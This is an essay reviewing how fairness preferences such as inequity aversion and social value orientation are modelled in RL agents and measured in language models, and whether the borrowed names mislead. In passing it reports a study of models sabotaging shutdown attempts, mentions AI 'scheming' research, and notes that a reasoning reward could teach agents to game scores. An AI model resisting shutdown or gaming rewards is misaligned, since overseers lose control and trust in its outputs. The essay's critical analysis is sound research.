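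The student sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain why it differs from the public. If students resembled the public, Epper and colleagues would have expected 20 to 30 of them to mostly equalise payoffs, but only one did. Age and education seem to account for much of the gap, while income doesn't. Nunnari and Pozzi found no significant difference in average alpha or beta between students and other groups, but they had few samples of non-students, and an average can stay the same while the mix of types changes.

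The mix of types appears to be fairly stable over time. In a German panel, 64.8% of participants were inequality-averse in 2016 and 67.8% in 2018. The clustering algorithm also found the same three types in a Danish sample and in two Swiss samples from 2017 and 2020. It's less clear how much the shares depend on the method. In Denmark, Hedegaard and colleagues used the sorting test and classed 23% of their sample as inequality-averse, while the clustering algorithm classed 37% of a different sample that way.

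Stable shares don't show that each person behaves consistently across different games. Fehr and Schmidt had named checking this consistency as one of the most interesting tests of their theory, and Blanco, Engelmann and Normann did so in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2006; journal version 2011). They had 72 people play four games once each, with no feedback until the end, and could calculate both parameters for 61 of them.

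Each person's alpha came from the lowest offer they would accept in an ultimatum game over $20. Their beta came from choices between $20 for themselves with nothing for the other person, and equal splits of various sizes. Someone who is indifferent between the $20 and $11 each has a beta of 1 − 11/20, or 0.45.

These values imply how people should behave in the other two games. One is a sequential prisoner's dilemma. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can either cooperate, which gives both players $14, or defect, which gives the second mover $17 and the first mover $7. For the second mover, cooperating has a utility of 14 and defecting has a utility of 17 − 10β, so people with a beta above 0.3 should cooperate and those with a beta below 0.3 should defect.

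The model had considerable predictive power for the group as a whole, but several of the correlations it predicts for individuals did not appear. Blanco and colleagues conclude that a person's measured inequality aversion explains very little of what they do in the other games. This is consistent with the evidence of stability, since people can give the same answers to the same test two years apart and still behave differently in a new game.

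An inequity-averse agent is more consistent than people are, because its designer can give it the same alpha and beta in every game. A population of such agents, with parameters drawn from human estimates, might match the average behaviour of a human group but not the behaviour of most of its members. People's inconsistency across games also casts doubt on de Jong and colleagues' suggestion that a designer could estimate their alpha and beta from a few test games and build agents to bargain with them. That may work if the test games closely resemble the later bargaining, but an agent that learned someone's alpha from an ultimatum game would have little basis for predicting whether that person will contribute to a shared project.

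## Fairness preferences in language-model agents

A language model can behave as if it cared about fairness without being given the Fehr–Schmidt parameters alpha and beta. It learns to predict human text, which includes many arguments about what is fair, and further training then rewards answers that people like. It may therefore pick up concerns that the Fehr–Schmidt and SVO formulas leave out, such as intentions and merit.

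Some researchers have a language model play the standard games and estimate its preference parameters from its choices. Others describe a preference in the prompt and check whether the model acts on it. A few fine-tune a model (train it further) to follow a chosen utility function. Many of the models they test are small enough that researchers can run them themselves, so the results may not hold for the strongest agents.

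### Estimating a model's parameters

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) collected about 120 dictator-game answers from each of ten open models, varying the sum, the wording and whether the model had to give a reason. In their version, the dictator keeps everything if the recipient refuses, so a selfish dictator has no reason to offer anything. Most models tended to offer around half. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

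Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the choices of nine models (Gemma 3 was left out because its choices never varied) and concluded that nearly all of them are more averse to inequality than people are. They report the logarithms of the parameters and use alpha for aversion to being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt call beta. Converted to Fehr and Schmidt's notation, eight of the nine betas are between 1.5 and 3.7, compared with a human average of 0.331. Taken literally, betas this high mean that the models would throw away their own money to reduce their lead.

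The estimates probably shouldn't be taken literally. When the dictator offers less than half, utility rises with the offer at a rate of 2β − 1. Above half, it falls at a rate of 1 + 2α. The fitted model also includes random noise of size λ, so the choices determine only the two ratios (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, which aren't enough to pin down three parameters. Microsoft's Phi 4, for example, has an estimated β of 1.48, α of 1.82 and λ of 0.31, but a β of 0.71, α of 0 and λ of 0.067 predict the same choices. With α set to 0, seven of the eight high β estimates drop to between 0.7 and 0.9, and only OLMo 2's stays above 1. The models that usually offer half do need a β above 0.5, but the data don't determine how far above.

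A dictator who gives away half of a fixed sum may not have a beta above 0.5. A joint-gain maximiser is indifferent between splits of a fixed sum and might choose half because it's the obvious number. Dodivers and Rafai address this in *Uncovering the fairness of AI* by multiplying whatever ChatGPT gives away. If the dictator has 10 and the recipient gets three times the gift, an equality seeker gives 2.5, a joint-gain maximiser gives all 10, and a player who always picks the midpoint gives 5.

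Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) report the broadest set of tests in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B 15 tests, including a version of the SVO slider. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighed their own and the other's payoff about equally and put almost no weight on inequality. This makes them joint-gain maximisers, whereas Cook and colleagues describe inequality-averse agents. The two studies used different models but also different tests, and dividing a fixed sum can't distinguish joint-gain maximisation from inequality aversion.

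### Generous proposers and undemanding responders

The ultimatum game also measures envy. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models what they would offer and what minimum share they would accept. They repeated each combination of model, stake and type of player 50 times. The last column of the table shows the alpha calculated from the average minimum, using the Fehr–Schmidt acceptance threshold.

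| Model | Average offer | Average minimum accepted | Implied alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

In human experiments with strategic games, the average alpha is 0.83. Four of the six models have far lower alphas, yet one of them, Llama 3.3, offers more than 40% on average. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar combination in earlier models. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game, but as responders, GPT, Qwen and Llama accepted lower offers than people. GPT accepted offers as low as $1 in all 100 simulations.

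Several models share as people with a fairly high beta do, but rarely refuse unequal offers as people with a high alpha would. Training models to be polite and agreeable could plausibly make them both generous and reluctant to refuse. This matters for groups of agents because, in Fehr and Schmidt's theory, envious players make selfish ones behave fairly. A group of generous agents that never refuse or punish would be easy to exploit.

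Average offers above half don't fit the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Araujo and Uhlig found that models often justified such offers as a way to avoid rejection. In one answer, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to an AI opponent.

The risk of rejection also makes ultimatum offers a poor measure of guilt. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates beta from the average offer, but a selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused will make generous ones too. Comparing the same model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games would help separate guilt from the risk of rejection. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) made this comparison for ten models. Only five offered more when the other player could refuse, so the risk of rejection doesn't seem to have raised the other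 five's offers.

### How stable the estimates are

A person's alpha and beta shouldn't depend on how an experimenter phrases the question, but a model's often do:

- **Role.** Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% when Cook and colleagues asked it to advise the dictator, 16% when they addressed it as the dictator, and 44% when they described the game in the third person and told it to play that part. Llama 4 Scout went from about 1% as an adviser to about 45% in either playing role. No single beta fits offers near zero and offers near half.
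- **Opponent.** Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a human who was facing one.
- **Stakes.** The sum made almost no difference in Cook and colleagues' dictator game. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, four of the six models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose from $10 to $10,000, by 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Gemma 3's offers rose, and GPT-5 mini's stayed about the same.

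A language model's SVO score can also depend on how the test is presented. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the six primary slider items to eight models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. They varied the order of the options and whether the model answered as a participant or predicted what a participant would choose. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it answered as a participant and as prosocial when it predicted a participant's answer. Reversing the order of the options, which leaves the choices themselves unchanged, lowered the average score for some models and raised it for GPT-5.4.

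People may also predict that others will choose differently from themselves, so the first change isn't necessarily a sign of instability. The effect of order is stronger evidence of instability, because people's slider scores change little over a week, whereas merely reversing the list can change a model's score.

### Telling a model what to prefer

A language model can be used to simulate people even if it has no stable preferences of its own, as long as it can work out how someone with a given preference would act. Saponara and colleagues tested this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. Whoever ends it gets 75% of a pot that grows with every turn, and the other player gets 25%. If neither player ends it, they get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. A selfish player who expects the other to be equally selfish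 ends the game on the first turn in both versions.

The human data came from more than 160 people in each version, who had also taken the slider test. Saponara and colleagues put 56 of the participants' slider profiles into the prompt, one at a time. Each prompt listed the six choices, the resulting angle and its label, and told the model to act accordingly or to predict what such a person would do. They then weighted the models' answers by how common each profile was among the participants.

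The table shows the average error in the probability of stopping at each turn.

| Version | Without a profile | With human profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing at the end | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Equal split at the end | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Higher SVO angles generally made the models less likely to stop, as they do people. But in the version of the game that ends with nothing, only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini fit the human data better than a coin toss at every turn. GPT-5.4 Mini also had the best fit in the other version, even though it mostly failed a comprehension test about the rules. It may have learned that prosocial people cooperate, but not understood which choice in this game is cooperative and why.

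The comparison also uses averages for the whole sample, so it doesn't show that a model predicts the choices of the person whose profile it received. A weighted mix of arbitrary characters might fit an average too. *General Social Agents* (2025) controls for this in a set of dictator games by including agents defined by a liking for a television show, taxidermy and swimming, alongside agents defined by efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion.

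Abels and colleagues tested a wider range of instructions in three games: a public goods game, one that required contributions to avoid a shared loss, and one that involved harvesting a resource that can run out. Their 24 plain-language profiles gave different weights to money, equality and the environment. Some told the model to care only about reducing inequality, and others to care only about increasing it. On a scale from −1 (inequality-seeking) to 1 (inequality-averse), the models' choices implied average weights of 0.98 when told to reduce inequality and −0.99 when told to increase it. Telling a model to value only its own payoff or only the other player's also worked well.

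Intermediate instructions worked less well. When the intended weight on inequality was −0.5, the choices implied −0.27 on average. An instruction to care only about the environment produced a weight of 0.99 in the shared-loss game but only 0.42 in the harvesting game. So a prompt can make a model clearly inequality-averse, but a designer can't count on it to produce a particular alpha or beta. The study's utility function also gives being ahead and being behind the same weight, so the study can't show whether a model's envy and guilt weights can differ.

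Instructions may also have less effect when they conflict with the model's own payoff and leave more room for interpretation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put models into repeated social dilemmas with an explicit moral context and found that they often didn't act in line with that context, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff.

### Fine-tuning with a moral reward

Fine-tuning comes closest to what Hughes and McKee did with gridworld agents, because it changes the model itself. The nearest relatives of their reward functions are the moral rewards of Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi. As *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes it, their method trains a model by reinforcement learning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the reward

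R = game payoff + α × moral reward for the action

where alpha is simply the weight on morality and has nothing to do with envy. Because the moral reward applies to an action rather than to a split of payoffs, it can depend on what happened before. A designer could, for example, penalise defection only against a partner who has just cooperated. Neither the Fehr–Schmidt formula nor SVO can express this rule, which is much closer to reciprocity.

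*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* replaces the reward for actions with a reward for reasoning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the agent's moral argument from 0 to 4, partly on whether the argument supports the action. This could teach the agent to give reasons for being fair, but it could also teach it to write arguments that score well. The experimenters hadn't checked the scores against human moral judgements.

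*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains GPT-4o to imitate choices derived from economic utility functions, without using reinforcement learning. One of these functions, *homo moralis*, gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The researchers calculated the best choices for each type of agent in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, with fixed beliefs about the other player. The model therefore learns what someone with a given preference would do in that game, but it might not apply that preference elsewhere.

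None of these experiments uses a Fehr–Schmidt or SVO reward, and it's unclear whether anyone has fine-tuned a language model with one. Doing so would be easier in one respect than training agents in Cleanup, because a designer can reward a language model once, at the end of a short game. The Fehr–Schmidt formula could then apply to the final payoffs without smoothing.

Such a reward might also help preserve what the model has learned from human text. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models start out fairly cooperative but become opportunistic when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on their own payoffs in social dilemmas. The researchers restored cooperation with a method that accounts for how the other agent learns, without adding a concern for fairness.

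### Intentions and merit

Human responders reject an 8/2 split far more often when the proposer could have offered 5/5 than when the proposer had no choice. The same four versions of this game would be easy to run with a language model, but no published study clearly does so.

The closest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026). Participants could give up to 30 cents to a stranger who had earlier made either a "Bayesian" judgement, which relies on group statistics, or an "egalitarian" one, which doesn't. The possible payoffs were the same in both cases, so a player who cared only about how the money was distributed would give both strangers the same amount. The median person gave nothing to the Bayesian stranger and 15 cents to the egalitarian one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave exactly these amounts in every trial, while GPT-4o's median was 15 cents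 for both.

No values of alpha and beta can produce Claude's behaviour, so at least one model responds to more than the split of payoffs. But Claude responded to a stranger's opinion about other people, not to how the stranger had treated it. Claude also did the same thing every time, while people varied a great deal, so a model can match the median person without matching a human population.

There is even less evidence on merit. A direct test would ask a model to divide money that came from work in one version and from a lottery in another, as in the 60-country study. Again, no published study clearly does this. According to Araujo and Uhlig, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, unlike people, rarely minimise inequality when they allocate resources. If so, the equal splits in the dictator game may be specific to that game rather than reflect a general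 preference for equality.

### Recall of famous experiments

A language model can also match human behaviour because its training data describes that behaviour. Descriptions of the ultimatum game often mention that people offer 40–50% and reject low offers. A model that repeats this pattern will yield plausible estimates of alpha and beta whether or not anything in it resembles a preference for fairness.

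The reasons that models gave Cook and colleagues suggest that this happens. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 wrote that it was betting that the other player would accept a small amount rather than nothing. Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game, but in the game the models were playing, a refusal would have left the dictator with the whole sum. Araujo and Uhlig, who also read their models' explanations, think that copying from the literature plays little or no role. But they warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer, and this also applies to Cook and colleagues' examples.

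Recall is less of a problem for simulating people than for predicting how an agent will behave in a situation that no textbook describes. In their simulations, Saponara and colleagues rely on the models having learned the link between SVO and cooperation, and some of their prompts name the slider test.

One way to test for recall is to disguise the game. When Cook and colleagues presented the division as a currency exchange, models kept more for themselves. This fits recall, but people don't expect gifts in a currency exchange, so someone with a real preference for fairness might keep more too.

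Changing the payoffs is a sharper test. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a version of the ultimatum game in which the responder receives 40 points for rejecting an offer, so a selfish responder should reject anything below 40. Responders face a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each, in both this version and the ordinary game.

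If the sum is 100 and the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a responder with the average human alpha and beta should reject offers below about 38 in the altered game and accept offers above about 24 in the ordinary one. Offers of 25, 30, 33 and 37 can therefore distinguish a model that calculates from one that repeats the usual human pattern. The first should accept them in the ordinary game and reject them in the altered one, whether it is selfish or averse to inequality, while the second would accept them in both. This test can rule out simple recall, but measuring a model's fairness would require further changes to the payoffs.

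### From single questions to repeated play

Abels and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to one-off questions predict how it behaves in an interaction. The models played each of three games in 500 scenarios, lasting one to five rounds, against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. Without instructions about what to value, the models that had weighed both players' payoffs equally in the questions put almost no weight on the partner's payoff in the games.

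If we ignore the environment, an agent that values its own and its partner's payoffs equally should contribute everything in the public goods game. Muse and Qwen instead ended up with high payoffs for themselves and low ones for their partners. Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, because the mismatch remained in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for. Saponara and colleagues also found no link between a model's own slider score and how it played the centipede game.

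Blanco and colleagues' measures also predicted individual people's behaviour poorly, but they predicted the group's behaviour reasonably well. For the language models, the questions did not correctly predict even average behaviour.

Abels and colleagues fitted their model to each instructed agent's choices in one game, then used the fitted model to predict the agent's choices in the other games. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the agent followed its instructions perfectly. Watching a language-model agent play a similar game is therefore probably a better way to learn how it will treat others than giving it a questionnaire.

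Even these games are short and have only two players, one of whom follows a script. No study appears to estimate a language model's alpha, beta or angle from single questions and then check the estimate in a long task with several adaptive agents, such as a text version of Cleanup. An earlier study, *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), found that models such as ChatGPT-4 and Bard resembled the average person in one-shot trust games, but rarely when they had to repay trust or play several rounds. This gives some reason to expect that estimates from single questions would poorly match behavior in a long task.

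*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) used a longer group game, Port of Mars, in which players trade resources and maintain a shared habitat. Players with low SVO angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. The researchers had assigned those angles in advance, so the result shows that a model can act out a given orientation among several players. It doesn't show that a test can reveal an orientation the model already has.

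## Whether the borrowed names mislead

Calling part of a reward function "guilt" does no harm if readers expect only what the formula does. A reasonable test is to ask what someone who knows the word but hasn't read the equation would predict about the agent. The name misleads if the reward function doesn't support that prediction. An inexact name can still pass. Computer memory works very differently from human memory, but few people expect a laptop to forget old files as a person would.

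### Five names and what readers would predict

The "inequity aversion" formula compares only rewards, so it does not distinguish a hard worker who is ahead from an idler who is ahead, although the name suggests that an agent minds only unfair gaps. "A dislike of unequal totals" would be a closer description but still inexact, because smoothing can penalise agents whose totals are equal if they earned their rewards at different times.

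The word "inequity" was already inexact in economics. Fehr and Charness explain that Fehr and Schmidt chose it because equity and equality can differ, but the Fehr–Schmidt formula measures inequality. Fehr and Charness mostly write "inequality aversion". Hughes and colleagues kept the older and more ambitious term and applied it to games in which some agents work and others don't.

"Guilt" is more misleading. People usually feel guilty about something they did, such as harming someone or breaking a promise. The beta term penalises an agent for being ahead, even through luck, but not for harming others without getting ahead of them.

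In economics, guilt aversion is a separate theory in which people dislike disappointing others' expectations. Fehr and Charness illustrate it with a game by Martin Dufwenberg. A wife pays for her husband's education, and he can then stay, which gives each of them 2, or divorce her, which gives him 4 and her nothing. Divorce is worth 4 − γτ to him, where γ is his sensitivity to guilt and τ is how strongly he believes she expected him to stay. If γ is 5, divorce is worth 1 when τ is 0.6, so he stays, and 3 when τ is 0.2, so he leaves. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, divorce is worth 4 − 4β, so he stays if β is above 0.5, whatever she expected.

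An economist who reads about "guilty agents" might therefore expect promises to affect how the agents act. In an experiment by Gary Charness and Dufwenberg, people shared 79% of the time when they had promised to and 33% of the time when they had not. But the beta term gives an agent no reason to act differently after making a promise.

"Envy" is the least misleading of the borrowed names. Readers would expect an envious agent to lower the payoff of someone who is ahead, even if it gains nothing and the other did nothing wrong. The alpha term produces this behaviour, as it did in the Take apples game. The word may even fit these agents better than it fits people, whose measured alpha in strategic games probably includes some anger at unkind treatment. However, Fehr and Charness use "envious" only for people who place no positive value on others' payoffs even when ahead. By their definition,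 an agent with only an alpha term is envious, while one that also has a beta term is inequality-averse.

Whether "prosocial" misleads depends on how the formula uses the 45° angle. Readers would expect a prosocial agent to welcome another agent's gain when it doesn't reduce its own reward. An agent that uses 45° as a weight welcomes it, but one that uses 45° as a target is worse off if the gain puts the other agent ahead. McKee and colleagues also use "prosocial" for behaviour such as cleaning the river, but their uniform 45° populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup, so those agents probably did little of it.

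An "altruistic" agent should want others to have as much as possible. McKee and colleagues illustrate altruism with a diagram in which a player takes the other player's payoff as its own, which is the weight form at 90°, but their agents use the target form. If such an agent has nothing, it reaches its 90° target as soon as the others have anything, so it has no reason to prefer that they average 100 instead of 1. The agent will give up reward, as its name suggests, but not for the sake of benefiting anyone.

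### McDermott's complaint and its successors

The best-known objection to names like these comes from Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which criticised AI researchers for labelling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called such labels wishful mnemonics. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they needed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it implements some part of understanding.

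If Hughes and colleagues had called the beta term G0034 instead of guilt, they could still have reported that it makes agents clean a river and give apples to a neighbour. Those results are decent evidence that the term makes agents more generous when they are ahead. To argue that it implements guilt, they would also need to show that agents respond to having harmed someone or broken a promise, and they tested neither.

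McDermott's complaint applies only partly, because Hughes and McKee print their equations next to the names, so readers can check what the agents learn from. But Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, doubts that knowing the details is enough protection, arguing that the human terms experts often use as shorthand can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how the experts themselves think. Mitchell extends the complaint to tests named after the skill researchers hope to measure. For example, after programs beat people on narrow tests of "reading comprehension", news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

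Recent criticism is mostly about language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, and warns that scientists as well as laypeople overestimate non-human agents that act somewhat like people. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a study that used the language of self-preservation to describe models that sabotaged attempts to shut them down. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

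The risk is somewhat different for agents with a built-in fairness formula. When a language model resists shutdown, researchers have to guess at the cause, and a human term can suggest the wrong one. An inequity-averse agent has a known reward, because its designers wrote the formula. Readers are more likely to go wrong by assuming that the agent shares other features of human fairness, such as a concern for merit.

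Gupta and colleagues also warn that two papers on "deception" may measure entirely different things. The term "social value orientation" clearly has the same problem, since McKee's and Madhushani's teams use it for reward functions that often favour opposite actions.

Grammar can also mislead. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a verb like "says" presents a chatbot as a speaker with intentions. The phrase "guilty agents" similarly presents a number in a formula as a character trait. Freire and colleagues accept that some "as-if" descriptions of AI systems are useful, but they want descriptions to be based on how a system works and what it has demonstrably done.

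### What the names contribute

The borrowed names also help readers by showing where a formula came from and pointing to decades of experiments on people. Someone who reads "inequity aversion" can look up how people respond to effort, luck and intentions, then ask whether the agents do the same. Few readers would have thought to ask if the paper had said only "intrinsic reward term". The names therefore make the agents easier to criticise, at least for readers who look up the source.

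Researchers have also drawn hypotheses from the human research behind the names. Hughes and colleagues wanted to learn what makes individuals in human groups cooperate, and to build agents with the same tendencies. In the human research, inequity-averse people support cooperation both by resisting an advantage over others and by punishing free-riders. Hughes and colleagues therefore expected guilt to make defection less attractive directly, and envy to support cooperation through punishment.

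Both predictions held in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, although the envy result did not replicate in Mohamed and colleagues' rerun. Hughes and colleagues explain why each term suits a particular game only when they discuss the results, so that explanation looks less like a successful prediction. The hypothesis required separate terms for being ahead and being behind, but it didn't require calling them "guilt" and "envy".

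McKee and colleagues provide a second example. They quote a 1978 observation by the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut that, in a number of games, if one person acts prosocially, the other does better by following their own payoffs than by being prosocial too. Something similar happened in the all-altruist populations, where most agents gave up reward and a few specialised in taking it. McKee and colleagues call the resulting inequality unexpected, then note the "striking parallel" with Kelley and Thibaut's observation. So the literature behind the name contained a useful warning, but McKee and colleagues seem to have recognised it only afterwards.

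*Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article by Bender (2026), reports that Iris van Rooij and colleagues defend computational models as a way to study the mind, provided that nobody confuses the model with the human system it represents. By that standard, a formula called "guilt" can be useful in research on human cooperation as long as its users remember how much of guilt it omits.

### How the qualifications fare in later work

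Hughes and colleagues introduce envy and guilt as colloquial names and call the two penalties "reductionist models" of them. In the discussion section, however, they write about "our guilty agents" without repeating the caveat. McKee and colleagues define an agent's social value orientation as its "target distribution of reward among group members", so a careful reader can see that the agent pursues a ratio rather than the others' welfare.

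Madhushani and colleagues repeat the wording of the qualification about targets, although their agents use a different mechanism, in which the angle is a weight.

More recent papers vary. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026) call the Hughes agents backward-looking, a limitation that Hughes and colleagues had stated themselves.

Driving researchers have used the term even more loosely. *SocialTraj* (2025) still treats a driver's orientation as a preference that lasts at least for a short time, but *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses the name for an angle that describes the current encounter. Someone who knows the psychology would expect the angle to help predict how the same person will behave tomorrow. These papers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a reader can't infer the mechanism from the name.

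### Readers of the equation and readers of the label

The names probably do little harm to researchers who read the equation, because they can see that the beta term depends on a gap in smoothed rewards and can tell the two SVO formulas apart. Designers who choose an agent from a summary and policymakers who read only the label don't see these details, so the names could mislead them.

Suppose a city installs "prosocial" traffic lights at two junctions, and each junction's controller earns a reward for every car it lets through. Officials would probably expect the controllers to let as many cars through as possible overall, but the label could truthfully describe either of two designs. If 45° is used as a weight, the controllers would try to maximize that total. If it is used as a target, and the penalty for missing it is large enough, a controller that lets 5 cars through while the other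 lets 9 through could gain by causing a jam at the other junction.

Gupta and colleagues consider the argument that policymakers need words like "deception" because overly technical language can obscure urgent risks. They agree that researchers should keep such words, but want each study to define them concretely and state what the definition excludes. The case for shorthand seems weaker for fairness terms, because an official is likely to ask more questions after hearing "deception" but may ask fewer after hearing "altruistic".

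Technical language can exclude people. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many prominent AI benchmarks mislead the public into thinking that systems are becoming more human-like, and shut out policymakers and journalists by making AI seem impossible to understand. Replacing "guilt" with an equation would solve the first problem but not the second.

### Plainer names

The table gives possible replacements. "Prosocial" and "altruistic" each need two, because each covers two mechanisms.

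| Borrowed name | Plainer name |
|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Penalty on differences in smoothed reward |
| Guilt | Penalty for being ahead |
| Envy | Penalty for being behind |
| Prosocial, as a target | Target of equal rewards |
| Prosocial, as a weight | Equal weight on own reward and others' average |
| Altruistic, as a target | Target of no reward for oneself |
| Altruistic, as a weight | Weight on others' reward only |

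"Penalty for being ahead" seems a better name than "guilt". It is short and easy to understand, and readers wouldn't expect it to depend on a promise. "Target of no reward for oneself" is clumsier, but it would immediately make a designer wonder whether they want such an agent.

Replacing "inequity aversion" with "penalty on differences in smoothed reward" has a bigger drawback, because it removes the link to the human experiments. Readers might also expect an agent to be penalized for inequality among the others, but the formula counts only gaps between the agent and each of them. The new phrase also leaves out the separate weights for being behind and being ahead.

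The name "Fehr–Schmidt penalty on smoothed rewards" would keep the link to the original model without suggesting that the agent recognises unfairness. Economists could also tell from it that an agent's beta of 0.05 isn't comparable with a person's. The name would mean very little to people who don't know the model, so a designer would still need to add a sentence such as "the agent loses reward when others have recently earned more or less than it has, regardless of who did the work".
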